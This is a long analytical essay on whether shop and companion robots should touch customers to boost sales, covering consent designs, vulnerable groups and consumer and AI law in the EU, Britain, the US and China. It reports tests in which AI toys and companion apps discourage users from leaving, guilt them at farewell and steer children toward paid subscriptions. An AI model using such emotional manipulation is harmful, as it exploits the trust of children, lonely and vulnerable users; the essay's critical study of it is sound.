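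Neither experiment is a good argument against a rule that robots must ask first, because both robots only announced or explained a touch that was going to happen anyway. Even in the nursing experiment, 11 of the 28 students who received no warning wrote afterwards that they would have liked one. Average comfort is also the wrong test for such a rule, because a question lets people refuse the touch, even if it may feel awkward to those who would have accepted it. China's proposed standard on intimate contact would at least require an answer as well as an announcement.

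Asking permission first might also make the practice unprofitable. In the earlier illustration, patting 1,000 customers produced 20 additional sales. If the robot asked first and only 5% said yes, it would pat 50 people and gain one sale. That sale would probably not cover the cost of the time spent asking. A company might then test which wording gets the most people to agree, so a rule would need to specify what the question must contain.

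### Does telling people remove the influence?

The best evidence on telling people about an influence comes from research on nudges, especially defaults, the options that apply unless a person chooses another. These studies did not test touch. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care, covering five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The boxes already ticked favoured comfort for some people and prolonging life for others.

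The researchers told half of the participants about the defaults before they filled in the form and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with no boxes ticked in advance. The table shows how often people chose comfort over treatment, averaged across the five treatments.

| When people learned about the default | Comfort ticked in advance | Treatment ticked in advance | Gap |
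|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect but not eliminated it. The remaining effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but for only one of them individually. A firm preference seems to have protected people better than the warning did. When the form asked about their overall goal, more than three-quarters chose comfort whichever box the researchers had ticked. A customer who comes in determined to spend 200 yuan may be similarly hard to sway, with or without an explanation.

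Later experiments have mostly found that people follow a default about as often when they know about it as when they don't, and sometimes more often. But most of this research concerns defaults, and nearly all of it took place online or in laboratories.

Disclosure could be more or less effective for a pat than for a ticked box. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort, but a pat involves no obvious equivalent, so disclosure might spoil a pat that works by seeming friendly. It might still do little about the awkwardness of refusing, as with the explained pat.

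Experiments suggest that a robot's touch can still influence people who have agreed to it. The accompanied visitors at the Boston museum seemed to respond to contact that the robot had openly offered, as did Ren and Belpaeme's players. In another experiment by Shiomi and colleagues, a two-metre robot resembling a bear asked people for a hug before a conversation. The 16 people it hugged back talked to it for longer than the 16 who hugged it but got no hug back, and more of what they discussed was personal.

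Those people had agreed to a hug, but nobody had told them that it might make them more talkative. They also believed that the robot was working by itself, when a hidden operator was listening through a microphone and choosing its replies. A shop customer in the same position would have agreed to the touch without knowing its effect or who was listening.

If a customer understands the effect and still says yes, it is hard to see why the company should not pat them. People go to wine tastings knowing that a few glasses may make them spend more. Loewenstein and colleagues see the persistence of the default as good news, because it suggests that nudges need not rely on deceit. It is less reassuring for a customer, because knowing about an influence is of limited use to someone who cannot correct for it. The second form suggests that even a chance to choose again may not fully correct it. A right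 to return the pan would help, but some customers would probably keep a pan that they would not have bought without the pat.

### Designs that leave the customer in control

The simplest way to give customers control is to let them start the contact. A robot could hold out an open hand, say what the gesture is for and stop short of touching. The customer would then have to reach out and touch it, so doing nothing would count as a refusal. This would suit a handshake better than a pat, which may be an advantage because customers would easily notice a handshake starting.

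A robot can also give people space when they touch it. In the experiment by Lehmann et al., people touched the hands of two robots, and both robots then leaned back. Of the 54 participants, 47 noticed the movement and 40 rated it positively. A shop robot that leaned back after an accidental bump would therefore probably not seem rude, though the participants in the experiment had touched the robots on purpose.

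Once contact has started, the robot should let go as soon as the person wants it to, which is one of Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker's rules for hugging robots. The usual safety limit on force is not enough to ensure this. The nursing robot stopped if the force on the arm exceeded 30 newtons, but during normal contact it moved its hand up or down to keep the force between 1 and 3 newtons, so the hand moved closer when the force dropped. That works for wiping an arm that is resting on a mattress, but a shop robot with the same program could follow an arm that was pulling away. A shop robot should instead treat a sudden drop in force as a signal to withdraw.

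Customers who refuse a robot's touch should get the same advice, prices and coupons as everyone else, and the robot should not look sad or ask again five minutes later. The shop could also let people refuse without speaking, by stepping back or keeping their hands at their sides, because some customers are embarrassed to turn down a robot in front of onlookers.

A shop could go further and allow no social touch from the robot's first recommendation until the customer has paid or left. The robot could still hand over a pan or steady someone who stumbled, and a customer could shake its hand on the way out. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the times of touches and recommendations in the robot's records, which is much easier than proving that a pat changed what someone bought.

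It is less certain how much influence such a gap would remove. The robot experiments provide only weak evidence that a touch works best during the request. If Hornik's bookshop result is even partly right, a touch at the door can affect spending throughout a visit, so a strict version of the rule would also ban touching customers as they arrive.

### The habit of saying yes

Many people click "accept" on website cookie notices without reading them, and they could come to answer a robot's requests to touch them the same way. A companion robot that asked before each of ten touches a day would ask 3,650 times a year. Its owner would soon say yes automatically, and the company would have thousands of records of consent that meant very little. Shoppers would be asked less often, but accepting cookie notices became a habit because so many websites show them, and the same could happen if every shop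 had a robot.

Asking less often would reduce the habit, but an owner who allowed hugs when setting up the robot might not expect one just before it suggests a subscription. A reasonable compromise would be to let one answer cover many touches of the same kind and have the robot ask again whenever the purpose changes, especially from comfort to selling. A refusal should last until the owner changes it, so the robot cannot wear them down by asking repeatedly.

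Automatic consent is less of a problem when the person starts the contact, because someone who is not paying attention will usually do nothing, and the robot will not touch them. Companies could also check whether people are listening. If nearly everyone agreed within a second, and as many agreed to let the company record their reactions as to shake hands, the answers would probably be automatic. A ban on touch while a price is under discussion avoids the problem altogether, since it protects even customers who say yes to everything.

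## Who is more exposed than the average customer?

There is some evidence that children are easier for robots to persuade than other customers, though it comes from robots that only talked. Arguments about robots that sell often assume the same of older and lonely people, but researchers have mostly measured how much these groups want or enjoy a robot's company, not how readily they buy what it recommends. Some other customers are exposed in a different way, because a touch they did not ask for distresses them whether or not they buy anything.

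### Children at a table of robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had groups of people say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious. Only one person in each group was a real participant, and the others, who were working with Asch, all gave the same wrong answer in most rounds. Participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with three Nao robots as the confederates. The 20 adults who sat with the robots did about as well as 20 who worked alone, while another 20 who sat with three people made significantly more mistakes. Children aged seven to nine followed the robots. The 22 who sat with them made more mistakes than the 21 who worked alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong.

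In those rounds, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Guessing would have produced about 50%, since there were only two wrong lines to choose from. A calculation from the published test statistic suggests that the children copied the robots in roughly 18% of the rounds where the robots were wrong, so even the children usually gave their own answer.

The robots in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment did not touch the children or sell anything. An adult experimenter had introduced the robots, and the researchers accept that the children may have been deferring to that adult. Children might defer to the business behind a shop robot in a similar way. The researchers did not seat children with other children, so the experiment does not show whether a robot influences a child more than a classmate does.

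The adults' resistance is only mildly reassuring, because they could see the right answer. A customer who knows little about pans has more reason to listen to the robot. The robots were also small, and Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might respond differently to adult-sized ones. They also ask whether people would comply more with a robot's product recommendations than with ordinary advertising, but their experiment could not answer this.

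### Toys that ask a child to stay

Some toys already on sale discourage children from leaving. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested toys with built-in chatbots for the American consumer group PIRG in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One was Miko 3, a small robot that is essentially a tablet on wheels. When a tester asked, "Can I go now?", it looked scared, covered its face with its hands and rocked from side to side. When a tester said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. The testers could not tell whether the maker had intended this. Another toy, Grok, sometimes suggested a new game when a tester tried to leave, while a teddy bear called Kumma let them go.

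Miko 3 also steered users towards paid content. After each exchange it displayed four suggestions, and the fourth sometimes opened stories or videos that required a $14.99 monthly subscription, whether or not the family had one. As Murray and colleagues point out, a frustrated child might then ask a parent to sign up, so the toy can help make a sale without persuading the parent itself.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes similar tests of Miko 3 and two other toys, using accounts set up for children aged 6 to 13. When a tester ignored a toy called Bondu, it sent several messages to get their attention. Some toys offered themselves as constant companions but limited free use to 30 hours a month, which a child playing for 90 minutes a day would use up in 20 days. A tester also asked Miko 3 whether it wished it could hold their hand. It said that it did, and that holding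 hands would be a nice way to show friendship. A home robot with working hands could actually hold a child's hand.

Keeping a child talking may create other risks. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the safety filters of two of the seven toys became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

The testers were adults, however, so their reports describe the toys' behavior but not children's responses to it. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay calls young children "especially susceptible" to false trust and friendship from such toys (Michigan Public, 2025), which is plausible and fits the experiment with the lines. But neither set of tests recorded whether a child stayed longer because a toy looked scared, or asked for a subscription because of what the toy displayed.

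### Old age, dementia and the price of comfort

There is less evidence that older people are easy to sway, so age alone is a poor guide to who will be persuaded to buy. Vollmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become less susceptible to social influence as they age, but note that findings conflict. Willemse and van Erp's donation experiment included participants as old as 78, but it was too small to support conclusions about the oldest of them.

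Dementia is a stronger reason for concern, because it can affect whether someone understands an offer or remembers accepting it. A person who has forgotten yesterday's purchase may buy the same thing again, and a right to return goods is of little use to someone who doesn't remember buying them.

Research on robots for people with dementia has mostly been about comfort. Valori and colleagues cite studies in which pet-like robots improved the well-being of people with dementia and helped people manage anxiety, but warn that evidence for robots in care is often limited. In *Human–Robot Intimacy*, Bertoni, Klaes and Pilacinski (2024) describe a care home study in which residents felt less lonely after spending time with PARO, a robot seal, and interacted more with each other while it was there. A session with PARO can also bring company and attention from staff, so a fair test would give other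 residents the same attention and an ordinary soft toy.

These results concern a robot that people stroke and that sells nothing. They matter commercially because the better a robot comforts someone, the more its maker can charge the family, even if touch never affects anyone's judgement. Suppose that a woman with dementia settles in the evening only with a robot on her lap, and its maker raises the subscription from 20 to 40 euros a month. Her son may see what the company is doing and pay anyway, because his mother would otherwise be distressed.

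A robot's maker, unlike a medicine's, can change the product remotely after someone has grown attached to it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) mentions that users reported something like grief when Replika, an AI companion app, removed its erotic roleplay feature.

### Wanting touch and giving in to it

A lonely person may want a robot's touch more than other people do without being more easily persuaded by it. There is a little evidence that lonely people want it more. Bertoni and colleagues describe a study of American men with a particular interest in Japanese pop culture, in which shy and isolated men were more open to sex robots and to buying one. However, these men are an unusual group, and a sex robot is a very different product from a pan. None of the robot-touch experiments in the earlier sections compared lonely people with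 others, so they don't show whether lonely people are more easily persuaded.

Lonely customers could still be more exposed because they meet the robot more often. Suppose a pat makes every customer 2 percentage points more likely to buy an extra. Someone who visits the shop twice a year would buy 0.04 more extras a year because of it. Someone who comes in twice a week to talk to the robot would buy about two more, even though each pat has the same effect on them as on anyone else. The real number would probably be lower, because regular visitors may tire of the pat or run out of things to buy.

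It would take a large trial to show that lonely people also respond more to each pat. If a pat raised purchases from 10% to 12% among most customers and from 10% to 14% among lonely ones, researchers would need about 32,000 customers, half of them lonely, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could let its software learn which customers buy more after a touch, and so find and use such a pattern without asking who was lonely.

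The nearest commercial evidence comes from companion apps, which use text rather than touch. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. 200 times per app, they had a language model chat with the app and then say it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

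Five of the apps produced such replies in 374 of 1,000 farewells, or 37.4%. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The paper's abstract gives the 37% figure alongside the total of 1,200 farewells, but the rate across all 1,200 is 31%.

Most users never trigger these replies, because they leave without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, people said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time. But the share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to keep them from leaving.

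To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Bot's reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
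| It describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| It needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the polite goodbye. The paper's headline claim that they increased engagement by "up to 14×" matches the increase in the number of messages. The time people spent rose about sixfold at most, which was less than a minute and a half.

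Part of the effect may have little to do with emotion. The polite goodbye ended the conversation, while the other replies left something to respond to. A friendly question about the user's evening might also have kept people there, but the researchers did not test this. The participants were also saying goodbye because the researchers told them to, and may have been in less of a hurry than people who needed to leave.

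People seemed to stay out of curiosity and anger, and the analysis showed no role for enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. This fits the idea that people find it awkward to refuse a machine, as some may after a robot pats them.

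The message about grabbing the user's arm was the closest the experiment came to touch, but it was only text. Of the people who wrote back to it, 33% reacted negatively, a higher share than for any other message. Someone whose arm a robot held might react more strongly, or might feel less able to leave.

The experiment used ordinary adults, who bought nothing. It shows that a well-timed appeal can delay people who are not especially lonely, but not whether lonely people would stay longer. In a later experiment by the same team, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. This is speculation, but a lonely user with nobody else to talk to might be slower to quit, which would make the tactic less risky for the company.

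### People who do not want to be touched

Some autistic people find unexpected touch painful or overwhelming, and a survivor of assault may be frightened by being touched without warning. A robot's pat can harm them even if it doesn't affect what they buy. In the earlier illustration, a million encounters produced 20,000 additional sales. If 1 customer in 100 found the pat distressing, those encounters would also distress 10,000 people, or one for every two additional sales.

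Experiments on robot touch probably understate this problem, because people who hate being touched are unlikely to volunteer, and researchers may exclude those who do, as Hoffmann and Krämer did with one student. In Valori and colleagues' study of comics, only 4 of the 152 readers reported a condition such as autism or ADHD. Compared with other readers, those who disliked touch did not think the characters felt worse, and they rated the characters as less stirred by the contact. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, but reading about a touch is much easier to bear than receiving one.

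Dislike of human touch does not always extend to robots. Two participants in the soft-robotics experiment described earlier preferred the robot's touch. A shop therefore cannot tell from a diagnosis who would mind a pat, and most customers would object to being asked about their diagnoses, so it would have to ask everyone whether they mind being patted.

Gender also matters, but not in a consistent direction. In the studies described earlier, accidental touch in shops made anxious women especially tense, but a touch made a scolding robot seem fairer to women watching it. Bertoni and colleagues report that women accept sex robots much less readily than platonic ones, while men feel much the same about both. Women may also be warier of intimacy from a shop robot, and so object more to a pat whose purpose is unclear, but research on sex robots is weak evidence for this.

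Culture could also change the effect of a pat. According to a review by Bertoni and colleagues, making a robot seem more emotionally human makes Japanese people more comfortable with it and Americans less so. In another study they describe, Japanese participants felt more intimacy with a robot that patted them than with one that stroked or gripped them. A caring pat might therefore please Japanese customers but put off American ones. The review should be read with some caution because it appears to reverse Li and colleagues' result, stating that people were more aroused when touching a robot's head than its buttocks. Bertoni and colleagues also report that people of any culture accept robots more as they get used to them, so the current differences may shrink.

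### Comfort without a sales pitch

Calling whole groups vulnerable can be patronising. An eighty-year-old widow who buys a robot to hug may have thought carefully about the purchase, and a rule that kept it from her for her own protection would insult her and deprive her of comfort. Bertoni and colleagues describe a similar problem for disabled people, whom others often treat as almost asexual and who may value an intimate robot partly because it does not judge them. The label can also be wrong, since there is little evidence that older or lonely people are easier to persuade.

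One reply is to limit selling instead of touch. The widow's robot would be allowed to hug her as often as she liked, but not to recommend a purchase. Its maker could send the renewal notice by post, so that she could read it when she wasn't holding the robot. The rule would apply to every owner, so nobody would have to decide who counts as vulnerable.

Flourish, which focuses on well-being, shows that a companion app can let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay. It was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons at the time of the study. One app is not enough to establish that the business model explains this behaviour, but the example suggests that companionship and sales pressure can be separated, at least in text.

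A ban on selling would have drawbacks. Makers might charge more for the robot itself, and an owner with poor eyesight may want to order groceries by voice. A narrower rule would let the robot take orders when its owner asks but forbid it to make offers of its own. Companies would look for ways around that rule, for instance by having the robot complain about its old software until the owner asks what an upgrade costs.

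Such a rule also wouldn't help the son whose mother depends on the robot, because the company can send the higher bill by post. He would be better protected if the company fixed the price for several years when it sold the robot. Customers who cannot bear to be touched need a limit on the touch itself. If the robot asks first, they can refuse, and customers who find its touch comforting can still accept it.

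The objection that protection is paternalistic is weakest for children, since adults already decide what children may buy. In a poll cited by Common Sense Media, 56% of parents said they did not want AI toys to be companions for their children, and 22% said they did. A toy that begs a child not to leave therefore goes against the wishes of many of the people who pay for it.

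## What the law says about a selling robot's touch

The main consumer and AI laws of the European Union, Britain, the United States and China have no specific rule for a robot that pats customers to sell them something. Under the general rules, a single polite pat in the pan shop would probably be lawful in all four places in December 2026, as long as the customer has not objected and the shop handles its recordings properly. A company is much more likely to break the law if its robot keeps hold of a customer's arm, targets people with dementia or uses recordings made without consent to learn whom to touch.

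### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to establish every element in the table.

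| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The pat in the pan shop |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Yes, if the robot works out its own replies or movements. A machine that only follows fixed rules may fall outside the Act |
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable for a pat the customer feels, stronger for one the customer doesn't notice |
| An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, because the customer knows both prices and the robot tells the truth |
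| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Yes, for any customer whom the pat sways |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Almost certainly not |

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes subliminal stimuli "such as" sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive. "Such as" means the list is not exhaustive, so an imperceptible touch could count too. The recital also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Critics could argue that a pat on the forearm is one of these, but they would need evidence that customers cannot resist it.

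The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. One of their examples of a manipulative technique is background sound or images that alter people's mood, for instance by making them anxious. A pat that sells pans by cheering people up is a milder version of this. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. A company therefore could not excuse a pat timed to the mention of the price just because the robot learned to do it in training. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which have the final say on what the Act means.

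The pan-shop case fails mainly because the customer suffers little harm. He or she spends an extra 200 yuan, about 30 dollars, and takes home a usable pan. The Act protects groups as well as individuals, and its recital covers harm that builds up over time, so a regulator might try to add up the losses of all the customers a fleet of robots had patted. But under the same recital, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A case against a home robot that used hugs to get at its owner's savings would be much stronger.

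Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique, so an ordinary pat could be enough. Suppose a robot sells a woman with dementia the same 400-yuan pan every week for a year, because she forgets each purchase and always responds to the pat. A court could well regard her loss of 20,800 yuan as significant. Loneliness is not on the list, but a lonely customer may also be old, disabled or poor.

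The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is probably obvious with a plastic robot that has a screen on its chest, but customers can know that it is a robot without knowing why it is patting them.

### Pressure and the average consumer

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to sellers whether or not they use AI, and it does not require significant harm. It bans aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

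The cookware company arguably has power over the customer, because it may know from its records which people respond to touch. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission warns about this kind of knowledge, giving the example of a company that targets advertisements at a teenager when it can tell they are in a vulnerable mood. Pressure is harder to establish. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about the phone company Orange Polska, whose couriers waited while customers signed contracts at home. The court held that waiting was not aggressive in itself, but that a courier's behaviour could become so if it made customers uncomfortable or clouded their thinking enough to significantly impair their freedom of choice. A one-second pat hardly does that, but a robot that held a customer's forearm until they chose a pan might.

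Even without pressure, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care and good faith that customers can expect from an honest trader, and appreciably impairs the average consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Secretly testing pats on thousands of people might fall short of professional diligence. Impairment would be harder for a regulator to show. In the earlier illustration, a pat changed the decisions of only 20 customers in every 1,000, so the company could say that the average consumer was unaffected.

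That defence might not succeed, because the average consumer is a legal standard rather than a statistic. National courts judge for themselves how a reasonably well-informed and observant person would react. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about a lender that offered insurance together with its loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even such a person's decisions. But the court did not say how many customers a practice has to sway. The standard is also poorly suited to the harm that critics fear most, a small effect across a huge number of people.

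The directive is stricter when a seller could foresee that a practice would affect a group of people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The court then considers how the practice would affect the average member of that group. A shop whose robot greets older people differently, as ASD's advertising describes, would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen their presence. The directive also bans telling children directly to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, so a robot that says "ask your mum to get this pan" breaks the law whether or not it also hugs the child.

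A passer-by whom the robot draws in from a shopping centre's corridor may also have the right to cancel the purchase. EU law normally gives people 14 days to cancel a purchase they made online or away from the seller's premises, but not one they made in a shop. However, a shop purchase counts as made away from the premises if the seller approached the customer individually somewhere else just beforehand. Whether a robot's approach counts as the seller's is untested, and countries can exempt purchases of up to 50 euros, which would cover many pans.

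### Recorded reactions and the planned Digital Fairness Act

The General Data Protection Regulation applies once the company records how an identifiable customer responds to a robot's pat, though it does not regulate the pat itself. The company needs a legal basis for each purpose and must tell people how it uses their data. Legitimate interest might justify brief filming for safety, but it is a much weaker basis for keeping the film to work out which customers a pat persuades. If the robot recognises returning customers by their faces, it uses biometric data, and the company would normally need their explicit consent. Customers can also object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop using it that way.

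Data protection law could apply to a company that records and learns from customers' reactions to a robot's touch, but not to one whose robot pats everybody and records nothing. Critics who object mainly to systematic testing would find this distinction sensible, but it does not help a customer who simply dislikes being touched.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at problems such as addictive design and personalised selling that exploits people's weaknesses. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. A proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states have agreed on a text, so in December 2026 the planned Act gives the customer in the pan shop no rights. The drafters have mainly had websites and apps in mind. The final text would cover a robot's pat only if it applied to selling by a connected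 machine in a physical shop.

### Britain's version

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the rules that implemented the EU directive, and its provisions on unfair selling have applied since April 2025. A practice is still unfair if it is misleading or aggressive, or falls short of professional diligence, and is likely to make the average consumer decide differently. Undue influence still requires a position of power and pressure, so a polite pat would probably be legal for the same reasons as in the EU.

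The British Act is more flexible about vulnerability. Besides age, health and credulity, it lists people's circumstances, which could include a recent bereavement or, perhaps, severe isolation. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The authority no longer has to take the company to court first, but it still needs evidence.

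English law on battery treats any intentional touching without consent as potentially unlawful, but makes a broad exception for the ordinary contact of daily life. In the leading case, *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), a police officer took hold of a woman's arm to stop her from walking away. The court decided that this was a battery, but said that people cannot complain of being jostled in a supermarket or tapped lightly to get their attention. A robot that brushes past a customer in a narrow aisle therefore falls within the exception. The pat in the pan shop is harder to classify, because the robot already has the customer's attention, but it is closer to a light tap than to the officer's grip.

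### American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices throughout the United States. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss to a large number of people can be substantial, which fits the argument about scale better than the EU's average-consumer standard does. Emotional harm is ordinarily not enough under the statement, so a customer's distress at being touched would add little to a claim of unfairness.

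To show injury, the FTC would need to prove that the pat in the pan shop made people buy things that were worth less to them than they paid. Extra revenue alone would not prove this. The company would argue that customers could easily have avoided any loss by choosing the cheaper pan. The FTC's best answer would be that people cannot avoid an influence they are unaware of, but it would have to prove that they were unaware. The FTC's 1980 statement also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as people with cancer who are sold fraudulent cures. A robot that wears down a customer with dementia fits that description far better than one that pats an ordinary shopper.

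Deception requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Everything the robot says about the pans is true, so the FTC would have to treat the pat as a false claim to care about the customer. Few reasonable adults would believe that claim even if a shop robot said it aloud. The case would be stronger if the robot said "I only want what's best for you" while software trained on sales chose which pan to recommend.

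American battery law protects people from contact that is harmful or would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity. Touching something a person is wearing or holding can count as contact. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court upheld damages for a Black guest after a hotel employee snatched a plate from his hand and shouted that he could not be served there. A robot's pat on a customer's sleeve is therefore contact, but most people would probably find it odd rather than offensive. The customer would have a much stronger claim if the robot patted them again after they had told it to stop.

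Because a robot cannot be sued, the customer would have to show that the company acted with intent. That is easy to show if its engineers programmed the pat. If the robot learned it in training, the customer could argue that managers knew from the records that their robots were almost certain to touch people. Some American courts require only an intent to make contact, while others require an intent to harm or offend, which a cookware company can plausibly deny.

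Some states now regulate companion chatbots, but these laws mostly don't cover robots in shops. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen, so a talking companion robot could fall under it, but the law exempts bots used only for customer service. New York's law on AI companions has a similar exception for systems that only serve customers or describe a company's products. Both laws mainly deal with telling people they are talking to a machine and responding to users at risk of suicide, so even a home robot could still hug its owner before offering an upgrade.

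A robot's cameras might pose a more immediate legal risk to a shop than its touch. Illinois requires companies to inform people and get a written release before collecting scans of their face geometry, and it lets individuals sue. If a robot there used face scans to track which customers respond to touch, the scans could cost its operator more than the touching.

### China's plan for a standard

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry invited comments on a plan to write a mandatory national standard called "Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements". According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), the ministry was consulting from 3 to 9 December on the project itself and listed what the future standard would cover. Entre Líneas' *¿Hacer match con un androide?* (2026), a Spanish version of a CNN report, describes the document as draft rules, but the standard has not been written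 yet. How it applies to the pat in the pan shop will depend on its wording.

The planned standard would require a humanoid to remind people continually that it is a robot, and to have a one-click switch to turn off its emotional mode. It would limit excessive emotional companionship and ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence. Users would have to actively confirm any "intimate bodily interaction". Nancy Dai, who studies how people interact with AI at City University of Hong Kong, told CNN that the confirmation requirement addresses something largely absent from everyday encounters with AI so far.

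Neither Xinhua's nor Stan's account of the plan mentions selling or defines "intimate". If the drafters define it by the body part touched, a pat on the forearm probably won't count, because people touch each other's arms freely. If they define it by what the touch communicates, a reassuring pat could count, but so could a friendly handshake. They could avoid both problems by requiring confirmation for any contact not needed for a task.

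The meaning of "user" matters just as much. The examples of close contact that Xinhua lists, such as home care, elderly care and childcare, mostly involve a person who lives with the robot or depends on it. In a shop, the company operates the robot and the customer only encounters it. If "user" meant the operator, the company could confirm the touch on its customers' behalf, and the rule would be useless there. The standard would need to require confirmation from the person being touched.

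The other planned requirements would change little in the pan shop. Customers already know they are dealing with a robot, and a single visit is unlikely to create emotional dependence. The one-click switch might help, but only if customers can reach it and it also stops gestures that come from the sales software. Otherwise, a company could turn off the robot's sympathetic voice but keep the pat.

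Some of the companies that would have to follow the standard are helping to draft it, including Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot, which made the robots in ASD's shops. They know what their machines can sense and record, so their involvement could make the rules more practical. It also gives them a chance to argue for a narrow meaning of "intimate". The ministry says no foreign government or international organisation has set a comparable standard, so makers elsewhere may copy the definition this one adopts.

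A separate set of guidelines from China's science ministry, published on 30 November, covers the research and development of intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers of robots for children, older people and disabled people should prevent "emotional manipulation and improper inducement". A longer Chinese report, Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), adds that developers of robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term company must not optimise them for longer use or stronger attachment. This rule does not mention sales, so a team that trained its robot to maximise purchases, with attachment as a side effect, could claim to have followed its wording.

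The guidelines may still matter when a company changes what an existing robot does. According to 刘垠 (2026), *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update or a change in how people use the robot, and repeat the ethics review if necessary. Reassessment would be reasonable if, for example, a company reprogrammed a visitor-guide robot to pat hesitant buyers. But guidelines carry less force than a mandatory standard, and a developer may regard the change as minor.

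### China's rules for AI companions

In April 2026, five Chinese government departments published binding rules on AI services that imitate people, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They ban these services from using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests, according to 经济参考报's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). Unlike the ban in the AI Act, this one does not require the harm to be significant.

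However, the rules cover only services that imitate human traits and provide continuing emotional interaction. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that customer service without continuing emotional interaction is outside the rules. The robot in the pan shop talks to most customers once, for a few minutes, about pans, so the rules probably don't cover it, even with the pat.

张颖 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, doubts that regulators can reliably sort AI services by type, because people also form emotional attachments to general-purpose chatbots. A lonely pensioner who visits a shop twice a week for company could become attached in the same way to a robot that remembers their stories. The operator would still call this customer service, but for that customer it would be much like companionship.

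The rules more clearly cover a companion robot at home. The definition lists text, images, sound and video, but the list is open-ended, so a talking robot that also touches people is probably still covered. If the robot hugs its owner and then recommends an upgrade, a regulator would have to show that the hug was emotional manipulation and that buying the upgrade was unreasonable. Buying an expensive subscription might well be reasonable if the owner uses it every day, but buying yet another would be unreasonable if the owner has already forgotten about several others.

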